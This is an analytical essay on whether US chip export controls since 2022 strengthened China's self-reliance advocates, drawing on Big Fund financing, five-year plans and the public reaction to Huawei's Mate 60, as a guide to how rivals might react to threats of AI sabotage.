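# Chinese techno-nationalism after US chip export controls, and what it suggests about reactions to threats of AI sabotage

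## The chip controls, China's self-reliance policy and the question

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, published rules that cut China off from the most advanced computer chips and much of the machinery for making them. Such rules are called export controls. They forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or require a licence for it. The US government had used them against individual Chinese companies for years, but the 2022 rules covered China as a whole. American officials have since revised the rules several times, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them.

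Critics of the controls often say that they strengthen the Chinese officials and firms who always wanted the country to make its own chips. A country that cannot buy chips has every reason to make them, and these officials and firms can now say they were right. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, reports this argument, but also a fact that complicates it: Chinese policy already aimed at self-reliance. The same dispute applies to harsher kinds of pressure that Americans have since proposed. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, rivals would deter a bid for dominance in artificial intelligence (AI) by threatening to sabotage it. If the loss of chips strengthened China's techno-nationalists, a threat against its data centres might do the same.

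### What the rules of October 2022 restricted

The rules covered chips, machines and people. BIS added certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to its list of controlled goods, and announced a "presumption of denial" for requests to export them to China. The restrictions applied to Nvidia's A100 and H100, then among the most important processors in the AI industry, and to some chips from outside the United States whose makers relied on American technology.

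The limits on machines applied to factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release of that day, gives the thresholds. Suppliers needed a licence to equip any plant in China that made:

- logic chips (processors) of 16 or 14 nanometres or below with non-planar transistors, where a smaller number means a newer generation;
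- DRAM, a computer's working memory, of 18 nanometres half-pitch or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

BIS applied the presumption of denial to Chinese-owned plants and judged plants owned by foreign multinationals case by case. "US persons", a legal term that includes American citizens and companies, also needed a licence to support chip development or production at such plants, even when they could not tell what the chips were for.

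AI developers need these chips because training a model takes a vast number of calculations over a large amount of data. Graphics processors, or GPUs, do many calculations at once, and a large model needs many GPUs working together, so training speed depends on how fast they exchange results as well as how fast each one calculates. Nvidia first responded to the rules by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of the banned chips with slower links between GPUs. The A800's link ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The Chinese firm DeepSeek used the H800 to train its language model.

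The US Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls on military grounds, citing nuclear and missile design, battlefield decisions and surveillance. But its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also says that China's ability to produce advanced chips at home "would be contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", a sentence that Chinese supporters of self-reliance could have quoted to make their case. Earlier controls had let China advance a few years behind the leaders. *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the new aim as keeping the thresholds fixed so that the gap would widen as the rest of the world advanced. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of trying to "maintain technological hegemony". In *Tech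 war*, Pan's South China Morning Post report from the same month as the rule, a Taiwanese analyst said that "a siege is forming".

The main changes since then, with those up to September 2025 taken from the Congressional Research Service's chronology, are these:

- October 2023, tighter. BIS extended the ban to the A800 and H800 and demanded licences for certain sales anywhere in the world to companies with a Chinese parent.
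- December 2024, tighter. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, along with more chipmaking tools. It added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence.
- January to May 2025, tighter, then looser. The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and the Trump administration dropped it in May.
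- Spring 2025, tighter. BIS required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had built to fit under the 2023 limits.
- July and August 2025, looser. BIS lifted a new curb on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets. It then approved the H20 for sale, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government.
- September to November 2025, tighter, then looser. BIS extended its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies and suspended the extension six weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs that pause to 10 January 2027.
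- December 2025 and January 2026, looser. President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, for a 25% fee. BIS moved such chips to case-by-case review on 15 January, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
- November 2026, tighter. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres, wherever they are, that supply significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, adds that sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need one too. That same week Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, without giving a reason.

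Most of the loosening concerned finished chips, and no change in this chronology relaxed the 2022 thresholds for equipping Chinese-owned factories. Washington's concessions therefore let China buy more chips without making it easier for China to manufacture them, and a Chinese reader inclined to distrust American supply would notice the difference.

### Self-reliance, chokepoints and the two sides of the debate

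Techno-nationalism is the view that a nation's security and standing depend on its own command of key technologies. Denis Simon, a professor of Chinese business and technology at Duke University, contrasted it with "techno-globalism" in a June 2021 essay for East Asia Forum. China officially calls the corresponding policy self-reliance (*zili ziqiang*), and its aim is to be able to make critical technology at home. An older form, *zili gengsheng*, goes back to Mao, and during the Cultural Revolution it was accompanied by isolation from the West. Deng Xiaoping largely abandoned it in his reforms. By Simon's account, even the 2006 "indigenous innovation" plan kept China's links to the world economy at its core.

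According to CSIS's study of the chip war, the mood changed in April 2018, four years before the October rules, when the United States barred ZTE from buying American chips. ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran. Its production stopped, and it was close to bankruptcy when Trump relented at the personal request of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Three months later *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, ran a series on 35 technologies where the country was most exposed, seven of them directly related to chips. The Chinese word for such a weakness is *kabozi*, "gripping the neck". The usual English word is "chokepoint", meaning a foreign-held technology without which Chinese production would halt. The clearest case is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon,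 where the Dutch firm ASML has a virtual monopoly on the most advanced machines.

Chinese opinion on how to respond to chokepoints ranges from self-reliance to integration. Self-reliance advocates are the officials, firms and commentators who favour domestic substitutes even when foreign products are better or cheaper. Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made their case in November 2018, telling the standing committee of the national legislature that China should "learn its lesson about importing core electronic components". Advocates of integration favour buying and cooperating abroad where that serves China better. Their classic statement, quoted in CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, a 2023 assessment of the controls, came earlier, from Hu Qili, minister of information industry in 2000. He pointed out that South Korea's chipmakers had built their fortunes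 on cooperation with the United States and Japan, and said that if China developed its industry behind closed doors, it would be "absolutely impossible to establish ourselves" in international competition.

Few people in Beijing want complete self-reliance or complete integration. The State Council's chip policy of July 2020, for example, exempted most Chinese chip companies from most import duties while describing imported equipment as a temporary need. Self-reliance advocates buy foreign machines, and advocates of integration don't object to good Chinese ones. They disagree about how much more to spend, and how much performance to give up, for a domestic product when a foreign one is still for sale. Export controls directly affect that argument because they change which foreign products are for sale and how much buyers can count on getting them next year.

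### The claim in three premises

The belief that American pressure empowers Chinese techno-nationalists, and that threats of sabotage would do so too, needs three things to be true.

1. After October 2022 self-reliance advocates gained influence in China.
2. The controls caused the gain, beyond what earlier plans would have brought.
3. Threats to sabotage AI projects resemble the controls in the respects that produced the gain.

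Causation is the hardest of these to establish, because the drive for self-reliance was already under way. The government had launched a national chip policy and its main state investment fund in 2014, and a 2015 roadmap set goals for replacing imports in key industries. In November 2018 Xi said that foreign protectionism was "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance". Sixteen months before the October rules, Simon already described Chinese leaders as backed into a corner. A senior American official told researchers at CSIS that "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven". If that is right, the October rules could have added little to the drive for self-reliance.

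I would not lean too hard on the eleven, though.

The official served the government that wrote the rules, and the remark implies that Washington lost no goodwill by imposing them, because Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a later paper from the same think tank, argues instead that the controls "clearly accelerated" a long-standing drive. The two judgements can both be true, since a leadership may have settled on its goal in 2018 and still have spent more, or overruled more doubters, because of the 2022 controls. The question is then how much the controls added, and simply comparing China before and after October 2022 would credit them with plans that officials had already made.

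The ZTE ban of 2018 was also an export control. If it strengthened self-reliance advocates much more than the October 2022 rules did, then American controls did empower them, but earlier than people usually say. A first serious threat of sabotage might be more like the shock of 2018 than the 2022 rules, which reached leaders who already expected the worst.

How closely the chip controls resemble sabotage depends on what produced the gain. Controls showed Chinese leaders that a foreign government could and would harm them, and a threat of sabotage would show them the same. But controls also took foreign goods off the market, which gave Chinese firms customers they would not otherwise have had. Sabotage does not do this. A data centre can be burned down whether its chips are Chinese or Nvidia's, so the natural response to the threat is hardening, meaning the protection of sites, staff and supply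 chains. If the gain came mainly from the lost imports, the chip case is a poor guide to reactions to threats of sabotage.

### How empowerment would show

Nobody outside the top of the Communist Party watches its leaders decide, and the Party does not publish the arguments that precede a decision. Chinese leaders have also become more guarded about this subject in particular. After the industrial plan Made in China 2025 provoked a backlash abroad, they stopped mentioning it in speeches, although CSIS's researchers see ample evidence that it still guides policy. When Xi spoke of self-reliance in November 2018, state news outlets cut the phrase from their international editions. So the influence of one camp over another has to be inferred from traces. Empowerment here means a measurable gain in four of them:

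- Money. State funds, tax relief and procurement shift towards domestic substitutes, by more than earlier budgets had foreseen. Sums are the easiest trace to count and the easiest to misdate, since funds take years to raise.
- Offices. People identified with self-reliance win promotion, or the Party creates new bodies and gives them authority over technology policy. A reshuffle can have other causes, such as a corruption case or a retirement.
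- Official vocabulary. Words such as *zili ziqiang* and *kabozi* spread from specialist writing into Party documents and leaders' speeches. Timing needs care here as well. The report to the Party's 20th Congress promised self-reliance in high-level technology and appeared within weeks of the October rules, but a text of that weight takes months to draft.
- Silence or conversion of opponents. Advocates of integration stop publishing, or begin to argue for domestic substitutes. This would be the most telling trace, because it concerns the losing side, but censors can also produce silence, and a convert may be repeating whatever is safe to say.

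A single trace is weak evidence, but a gain that appears in several at about the same time, and that earlier plans do not account for, would be good evidence.

Whether China's chips improved is a separate question, though people often confuse the two. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has produced seven-nanometre processors, but one specialist quoted in CSIS's 2023 assessment credits its access to Dutch and American machines. On that account, the success owed a good deal to imports, even if self-reliance advocates might claim it. If Chinese factories instead fall further behind, those who want more money for them have a stronger case and may gain budgets and offices.

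## State funds and policy decisions before and after October 2022

Beijing was paying for a domestic chip industry three decades before the October 2022 rules. The five-year plan that began in 1991 made chips a "main task" of the state, according to *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry*, an early 2021 survey in American Affairs by Chinese technology policy analyst Paul Triolo. The effort achieved little at first. From about 2000 the government took a more open approach. Industry veterans from abroad, many of them from Taiwan, ran new contract chipmakers such as SMIC, and Chinese design firms sent their work to factories in Taiwan. Much of the industry that Washington later restricted had grown through these ties to foreign industry.

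Self-reliance remained a goal in government plans. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper on chipmaking machines, Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, points to the government's 2006 science plan, which made self-sufficiency in chip technology a goal and started a set of "mega projects" to reach it. One of these, from 2008, funded Chinese chipmaking tools, including lithography machines from the Shanghai company SMEE. By early 2021, SMEE's machines could still make chips no more advanced than the 90-nanometre generation, while ASML's were being used for volume production at seven and five nanometres.

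### The 2014 fund and the 2015 targets

In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the chip industry, and the government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. This state-led fund buys stakes in chip companies and raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round. A "leading small group" under Vice Premier Ma Kai ran the policy, and twelve experts from government, universities, companies and the fund itself advised the group.

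Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of the following year, came with a technical roadmap. Its targets for chipmaking equipment cover much of the ground that American controls would later cover:

- half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nanometre production to be Chinese before 2020;
- 30% of the equipment for 20 to 14 nanometre production to be Chinese before 2025;
- a Chinese immersion lithography machine, the generation below the most advanced, before 2025;
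- a Chinese extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, the most advanced kind, before 2030.

Allen takes these targets as proof that Beijing meant to remove foreign equipment long before Washington gave it a reason. The Big Fund also bought into AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching machines, in 2015. Triolo gives the targets less weight in *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, his early 2024 sequel in American Affairs. He says engineers at the Chinese Academy of Engineering wrote them without regard to the market, and Chinese chip companies largely ignored them until 2023. Both can be right, since officials had written down the aim but the companies that would have had to buy the Chinese machines had not taken it up.

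These early policies also helped provoke the American pressure. Penny Pritzker, commerce secretary under President Obama, accused China of using the Big Fund to expropriate the world's chip supply chain. Chinese support for the industry featured prominently in the US Trade Representative's report of March 2018, which became central to the trade dispute between the two countries. ZTE lost access to American chips a month later. Chinese policy and American pressure influenced each other, which makes it harder to say how much the controls added to Chinese policy.

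### Decisions after ZTE and Huawei

The ZTE ban changed the kind of policy Beijing made. According to Triolo's 2021 survey, after a meeting in April 2018 a senior Party body took charge of a five-year project to make supply chains "secure and controllable", which meant replacing foreign hardware and software in critical information systems. Officials later ordered companies, above all the state-owned telecommunications operators, to phase out American chips, but not chips from Japan, South Korea, Europe or Taiwan. That exemption points to fear of one particular supplier rather than a general wish to replace imports, and it is some of the best evidence that American pressure, as well as the older plans, was now shaping decisions.

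The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and in 2020 it barred foreign factories that used American technology from making chips for the company. Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. According to CSIS's 2023 paper *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, self-sufficiency in chips had been a top priority of Chinese industrial policy since 2014 and also became a top national security priority after 2018.

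At Xi's urging, regulators opened a new stock market for technology companies in Shanghai in mid-2019, and SMIC raised nearly $8 billion there a year later. The Big Fund also raised its second round in 2019. The State Council's 2020 chip policy exempted qualifying producers of chips at 28 nanometres and below from corporate income tax for up to ten years. Chip designers, toolmakers and materials suppliers paid no tax for their first two profitable years and a reduced rate for the next three. In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee introduced the phrase "technology self-reliance" in the communiqué that set the direction of the next five-year plan.

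Allen adds that Naura, one of China's leading toolmakers, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration had imposed any controls of its own. But this was also three years after the US action against ZTE and only months after SMIC was added to the Entity List in December 2020. The 2015 stake in AMEC is much better evidence that China's drive did not depend on American pressure.

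Advocates of self-reliance had gained a great deal by 2021, but they had not won every argument, and officials were already worried about waste. Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the government on chips, warned a conference in late 2020 that enthusiasm for "All Made in China" was "getting too hot". Around the same time the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, complained of "chaotic" development and of companies that had rushed blindly into chip projects. One of the largest projects, a plant in Wuhan, had just failed.

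### Investigations, rumours and favoured companies

A corruption inquiry into the Big Fund opened in late 2021, before the October 2022 rules, and Triolo's 2024 article describes the arrest of a sizeable number of the fund's executives. Industry leaders also fell, including Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup, who had been one of the expert advisers to the leading group. The first big change in personnel in this period was therefore a loss for people who had run the self-reliance programme, and the October rules did not cause it. The inquiry did not discredit the programme itself. Part of Beijing's complaint was that the fund had concentrated on manufacturing and design and put too little into chipmaking equipment, where the new American rules would hurt most.

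Rumours of a one trillion yuan (about $141 billion) rescue package circulated in late 2022 and early 2023. Leading industry figures, including Wei, said they were not aware that anyone was considering such a fund, and the round that appeared in May 2024 was about a third of that size. Triolo suspects that leaders were reluctant to announce anything so large because Made in China 2025 and the Big Fund had both become targets for Washington once they were public. If he is right, the controls may have increased state funding while making it less public, and outsiders who count announcements will miss some of the increase.

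After the annual session of China's legislature in March 2023, a new leading group on chips apparently formed under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, though Chinese media mentioned it only a few times and quickly removed the references. Ma Kai had led a similar group as vice premier in 2014, so the new arrangement mostly restored an earlier level of political attention to chips.

A group of companies more plausibly gained influence. In March 2023 the government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC, AMEC and Naura at the center of a new self-reliance effort. CSIS judged that Huawei effectively led the group and had a privileged position from which to influence chip policy. Triolo's list adds the memory maker YMTC, and he describes the companies' privilege as access to government research. He quotes an unnamed observer who said the state would pay them to build and use Chinese tools "without any funding cap"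 to overcome American restrictions. Beijing has never confirmed any of this, and the two lists differ, so the details are uncertain.

If the reports are broadly right, Huawei gained a voice in policy after losing its foreign suppliers, which left it with more to gain from Chinese ones than almost any other company. But its interest in Chinese suppliers dates from 2019 and 2020, when Washington cut it off. By Triolo's account, officials already had domestic reasons to change course, because they had concluded that neither leadership by scientists nor market forces, working through the fund, had delivered enough. Writing in early 2024, he says the new strategy had been in preparation for roughly two years, which would put its start at around the beginning of 2022. The October rules probably sharpened a reorganisation that was already under way, and may well have determined who benefited from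 it.

### What the three rounds of the Big Fund can show

The Big Fund is the only part of this record that allows a calculation, because the state has refilled it about every five years. Its third round registered as a company on 24 May 2024 with capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). It had 19 shareholders, and the Ministry of Finance held 17.4%, according to the Chinese technology news site TechNode (2024). Six large state-owned banks pledged 114 billion yuan, a third of the total, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024).

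Fortune (2024) gives the size of the 2014 round and reports that the new round almost matched the first two combined, while MNI reports that it exceeded them. The 2019 round must therefore have been close to 205 billion yuan, consistent with the usual figure of 204 billion.

| Round | Capital, billion yuan | Multiple of the round before | Growth per year between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 | | |
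| 2019 | 204 | 1.47 | about 8% |
| 2024 | 344 | 1.69 | about 11% |

The fund grew faster after 2019 than before, as one would expect if the October 2022 rules had made the state more willing to spend. The 2019 round, at 204 billion yuan, was 1.47 times the size of the 2014 round. If the 2024 round had grown by the same factor, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. It was actually 344 billion, so only about 44 billion yuan ($6 billion), or 13% of the round, was above the trend.

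By this estimate, the October rules added only a little to the 2024 round. The estimate is weak because it extrapolates from a single increase, which is consistent with almost any pattern of growth. If the state had been adding the same sum each time (65 billion yuan) instead of the same percentage, the 2024 round would have been 269 billion, and the excess would be 75 billion. If it would otherwise have repeated the 2019 sum, the excess would be 140 billion.

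The 2019 round is also a poor baseline, because it followed the ZTE ban and came in the year Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. A trend that includes it already contains any effect American pressure had by then. If, at the extreme, Beijing would have repeated the 2014 round twice without any pressure, American controls account for 65 billion yuan of the 2019 round and 205 billion of the 2024 round, 270 billion in all. Estimates from the same three rounds therefore range from 44 billion yuan for the effect of October 2022, on the most modest assumption, to 270 billion for the effect of everything since the ZTE ban, on the most generous. Three data points can't show how large the rounds would have been if Washington had left China's chip industry alone.

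Motives other than responding to the US controls could also explain the 2024 round. Fortune wrote that the widening American effort "could be" moving Beijing to invest more, but also credited the recent successes of Chinese chip companies. Reuters' *China sets up third fund with $47.5 billion to boost semiconductor sector* says the American measures had given Xi's commitment to self-sufficiency "renewed urgency". The news outlet Caixin Global (2024) presented the round as a reset after the corruption cases. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Defiant Chip Strategy* says outright that Beijing added about $40 billion in response to the October rules, but its only evidence is that the money came after the rules. The controls aren't needed to explain the timing, because the previous round was five years earlier.

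The fund is only part of what the state spends. CSIS researchers have put government support for self-sufficiency in chips at more than $100 billion in one paper, at about $150 billion since 2014 in another, and in a third at hundreds of billions for toolmakers alone, counting investments, tax credits and subsidies. An excess of $6 billion is small compared with the differences between those estimates. Newer money has also come through other channels. Triolo noted in March 2026 that large Chinese banks were raising their lending to technology firms, some by around 30%. In October 2025, the China-US Focus commentary *China's Strive for Self-Reliance in Advanced Technology* (2025) put government funding for AI investment that year at about 400 billion yuan. It gives no source for the figure, but if it is roughly right, one year of AI funding exceeded the whole 2024 round of the Big Fund.

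### The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030

China's legislature adopted a new five-year plan in March 2026. Comparing it with the plan for 2021 to 2025 is useful because the earlier plan came after the US actions against ZTE and Huawei but before the October 2022 rules, so the comparison leaves out the shock of 2018.

The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated into English by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, commits the government to using "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and five other fields. The plan also promises to improve advanced chip manufacturing, speed up work on equipment and materials, and develop high-performance AI chips. It devotes a whole part to technological self-reliance.

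Several specialists compared the two plans in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum run by DigiChina at Stanford University. Triolo found the new plan sharper and more concerned with security. He wrote that the 2021 plan treated chips and AI as major priorities within a familiar programme of modernisation, whereas the new one is far more explicit about breaking bottlenecks and keeping control of critical technologies. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, against six in the 2021 plan. That increase is weak evidence of the controls' effect, because generative AI took off in the same years and would have featured heavily in the plan anyway. Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, called chips a "perennial" priority.

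Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, saw the effect of the controls in the plan's measures on computing power, which she reads as an attempt to get more out of the chips China already has. The plan provides for a national network to pool computing power and send work to underused data centres, tighter control over where local governments build new ones, and moving companies onto shared cloud services. Neither advocates of self-reliance nor advocates of integration would have needed such a policy in 2021, so it is clearer evidence of the October rules' effect than the larger sums for chipmaking, though it does not clearly support either side.

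The "unconventional measures", which other translators render as "extraordinary", remain undefined. In Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Schaefer notes that none of the documents from that session explicitly calls for sweeping replacement of foreign products or huge new subsidies in these fields. She found a clue in an article in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party's central training school. It defended extraordinary measures by citing the American CHIPS Act and its European counterpart, which used legislation, subsidies and localisation requirements to compete for industry. The article presented Western governments' spending on their own chipmakers as the example for China to follow, an argument that doesn't depend on export controls. Schaefer concluded that the direction had stayed the same while the urgency had grown.

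The list of six priority fields also suggests that the chip controls were not the only cause. The fields are integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Washington restricts some of these and has done much less to restrict others. A government responding only to the chip controls would have had little reason to promise the same extraordinary measures for biomanufacturing.

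The plan still includes language favoured by advocates of integration. One part concerns "high-standard opening-up", and a section on science promises to open research programmes and major facilities to scientists from around the world. How far officials will act on this language is unclear, but the plan does not show opponents of techno-nationalism falling silent or changing their position. The mood had also changed in a way that pressure alone would not predict. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials had mainly hoped not to fall too far behind the United States. According to the article, many researchers noticed an air of confidence in the new plan.

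### Did the controls speed things up, or was China already on its way?

Most analysts agree on the facts above but disagree about what China would have done without the controls. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in their CSIS paper that the controls "clearly accelerated" localisation, and they base this on how buyers behaved. The Chinese government had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were better. After 2022 the companies had their own reason to buy Chinese chips, since they might lose their foreign supply altogether. On this view, the controls gave customers and Chinese suppliers a shared interest, which planners had never managed to do, and Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market has risen sharply since. The three concede that comprehensive data on the pace of localisation do not exist.

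Allen collected the research spending of the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers and found that it grew very quickly from 2015 onwards. The percentage growth has slowed since 2021, although the sums remain large. If the October rules had caused a boom, growth should have sped up after 2022, but it slowed. One explanation he finds plausible is that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made Beijing and Chinese chipmakers want local tools more, while leaving Chinese toolmakers free to buy American parts and advice. On this reading, that desire was already close to its maximum by 2022, and the new rules removed the foreign help.

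Allen also offers a competing explanation for the slowdown. Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy foreign machines before the next round of controls, and the stockpiles may have cut into orders for Chinese ones. If so, the slowdown is temporary. Allen says the data are not enough to show that his first explanation is correct. He also acknowledges that his figures leave out SMEE and Huawei's new toolmaking subsidiaries. The government reportedly raised Huawei above the other companies in March 2023, so the sample excludes the place where the October rules are most likely to have set off new spending.

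Allen also compares industries. China came to dominate solar cells and built a strong electric-car industry, though the United States controlled exports in neither. For chips, he cites a September 2024 review of the 2015 targets by the research firm Bernstein, which expected China to beat them in chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss them in equipment and materials. Progress followed the difficulty of the technology, not the severity of the controls. This is a good argument against the claim that controls always backfire, but a weaker argument that they had no effect on China's effort, because Washington aimed its controls at the hardest technologies, where progress would have been slow however much Beijing spent.

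His last argument is a thought experiment. If the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines without restriction, he argues, China would buy them, copy them and keep building its own. He concludes that no American policy would persuade Beijing to stop trying to do without American chipmaking equipment. He may be right, and his argument answers critics who think open trade would have kept China dependent. But even if Beijing would never have stopped trying, it could have spent less, or listened less to Huawei, without the controls.

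Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measured different things. Allen's evidence is mostly about what the state wanted and what toolmakers spent, and it shows a strong drive before 2022. Shivakumar and his colleagues mostly look at what customers bought, which changed later. Both findings can hold, because a ministry can want Chinese machines for twenty years without a single factory choosing to buy one. Triolo's account fits both, since he describes companies that would still prefer the best tools available but have come under growing pressure to choose Chinese ones.

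The record on state funds and offices supports Allen's argument about October 2022 but counts against extending it to American pressure in general. Allen writes that the controls from ZTE onwards made "a massive impression" on Chinese leaders, and Caixin Global (2025) dates the intensified push for self-reliance from the American clampdown "since 2018". Advocates of self-reliance had won most of what they would win from the state before the October rules, with help from earlier American controls. Chinese officials have continued to cite American pressure. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy for AI, describes Xi calling for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software at a Politburo meeting in April 2025, and attributes the growing stress on self-reliance to tensions with the United States. American pressure had come to figure more in the leaders'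 reasons for the policy than in the policy itself, some of which dates from 1991.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Documents from before October 2022 would be the best evidence of how much that month's rules changed. Someone in the Ministry of Finance or the Big Fund must have discussed a third round in 2021 or early 2022. A draft from then would show that the rules changed little if it already proposed 300 billion yuan or more, and that they changed a lot if it proposed 200 billion. The corruption inquiry makes such papers more interesting but less likely to surface, because some of the people who would have written them were arrested.

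A fairer comparison would need pairs of equally difficult technologies, one subject to American export controls and one not. Chipmaking equipment can supply some, because the rules cover certain types of machine but not others that are about as hard to build. If state money and research spending rose faster after 2022 for the controlled types than for the uncontrolled ones, the controls would be the most likely cause. Bernstein's review compares whole segments of the industry, which is too coarse for this. The five-year plan could eventually supply another comparison, as Beijing reveals how much it spends on biomanufacturing and how much on chips.

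The research figures would be more informative if they included Huawei's subsidiaries and adjusted for stockpiles. Foreign suppliers said in mid-2024 that Chinese customers had bought machines faster than they could use them. Once those customers have put the surplus machines to use, orders for Chinese tools should recover if Allen's second explanation is correct and stay sluggish if his first is correct.

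China's spending on self-reliance should also slow when Washington relaxes the controls if it depends on them, but continue much as before if it comes from older plans. The loosening of 2025 and early 2026 is the closest test of this, but it left the limits on chipmaking equipment in place, so China had as much reason as in October 2022 to pay Naura and AMEC to build the restricted machines.

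## The Huawei Mate 60 in Chinese media and public opinion

Budgets and appointments show how far the state backs self-reliance, but not whether ordinary Chinese people think better of its advocates. Observers usually judge that by the reception of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone that ran on an advanced Chinese chip. When Huawei began taking orders for it on 29 August 2023, newspapers and social media celebrated a victory over Washington. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of the social media posts. The nearest substitutes are surveys and text studies of reactions to earlier American restrictions, mostly from 2019 to 2021.

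### From the cut-off to the phone

At the end of 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors. Both designed the chips themselves and paid the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. The Entity List ban of May 2019 did not stop this, because it did not cover chips from factories outside the United States. Washington extended the ban in May 2020 to chips that Huawei designed, and in August to any chip that depended on American technology. The cut-off took effect on 15 September, according to *Huawei Has Sailed Through Rough Waves, but China's Phone Industry Has Not* (2023), an article on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost.

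Huawei had stockpiled chips, but phone production uses them up quickly. It sold most of its phone business under the name Honor, and early in 2023 it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019. Huawei's share of the world market fell from nearly 20% in 2020 to 4% in 2022, according to The China Project's *Huawei's latest smartphone defies U.S. export restrictions*.

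The Mate 60 Pro went on sale without a launch event, and Huawei disclosed nothing about the chip. The phone cost 6,999 yuan ($960), and the first batch sold out within an hour. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China that day, and many people took the date as a message to her. Huawei has never confirmed this. Industry observers told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the company may have wanted to get ahead of Apple, which was due to announce a new iPhone on 12 September.

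The Canadian electronics-analysis firm TechInsights then took the phone apart and found a processor that Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon had designed and SMIC had made with its 7-nanometre N+2 process. In October Raimondo told a Senate committee that the reports were "incredibly disturbing" and that she needed "different tools" to enforce the controls, according to Fortune's *Why Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei smartphone incredibly disturbing* (2023).

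### Editorials, jokes and a chant

Some of the praise came before anyone had verified the phone's chip. A state-media editorial quoted by the South African news site TechCentral said Huawei's return was "enough to prove that the US's extreme suppression has failed". *Netizens excited over Huawei's latest Mate60 series* (2023), published by Global Times the day after the release, was more careful and repeatedly added "if true" to its statements about the chip. It reported that social media users called the phone the "best souvenir for Raimondo" and compared the timing with China's first test flight of its J-20 fighter in 2011, during a visit by the American defence secretary.

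The English-language state newspaper China Daily hedged too. CSIS's paper on the phone quotes state media as arguing that it "shows how ineffective Washington's tech sanctions have been". Those words appear in China Daily's editorial *Huawei smartphone thumbs nose at US sanctions* (2023), which attributes the view to "many" people and adds that it "may be too early" to treat the phone as proof that China can go on making such products. A week later, in a more confident editorial, *US cannot deprive China of right to development* (2023), the newspaper told American politicians to expect more such shocks.

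The jokes were about Raimondo. A doctored photograph showed her giving a thumbs-up above the caption "I, Gina Raimondo, am Huawei's brand ambassador". The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei's Latest Phone Breaks US Sanctions, Earning 'Thumbs Up'* relays the Washington Post's finding that sellers on the shopping site Taobao printed the picture on phone cases. The Independent's *China uses bizarre memes of US commerce boss to plug new phone* reports that the state broadcaster CCTV posted an altered video in which she boasts of her toughness on China and then poses with the phone. In the China Daily comment *Domestic tech powers latest Huawei phone*, Zhang (2023) wrote that people who spread a Weibo hashtag pairing her with the phone were mocking the US government, not her. The joke is that the official who was supposed to stop the phone ended up advertising it, which also credits American pressure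 with the phone's success.

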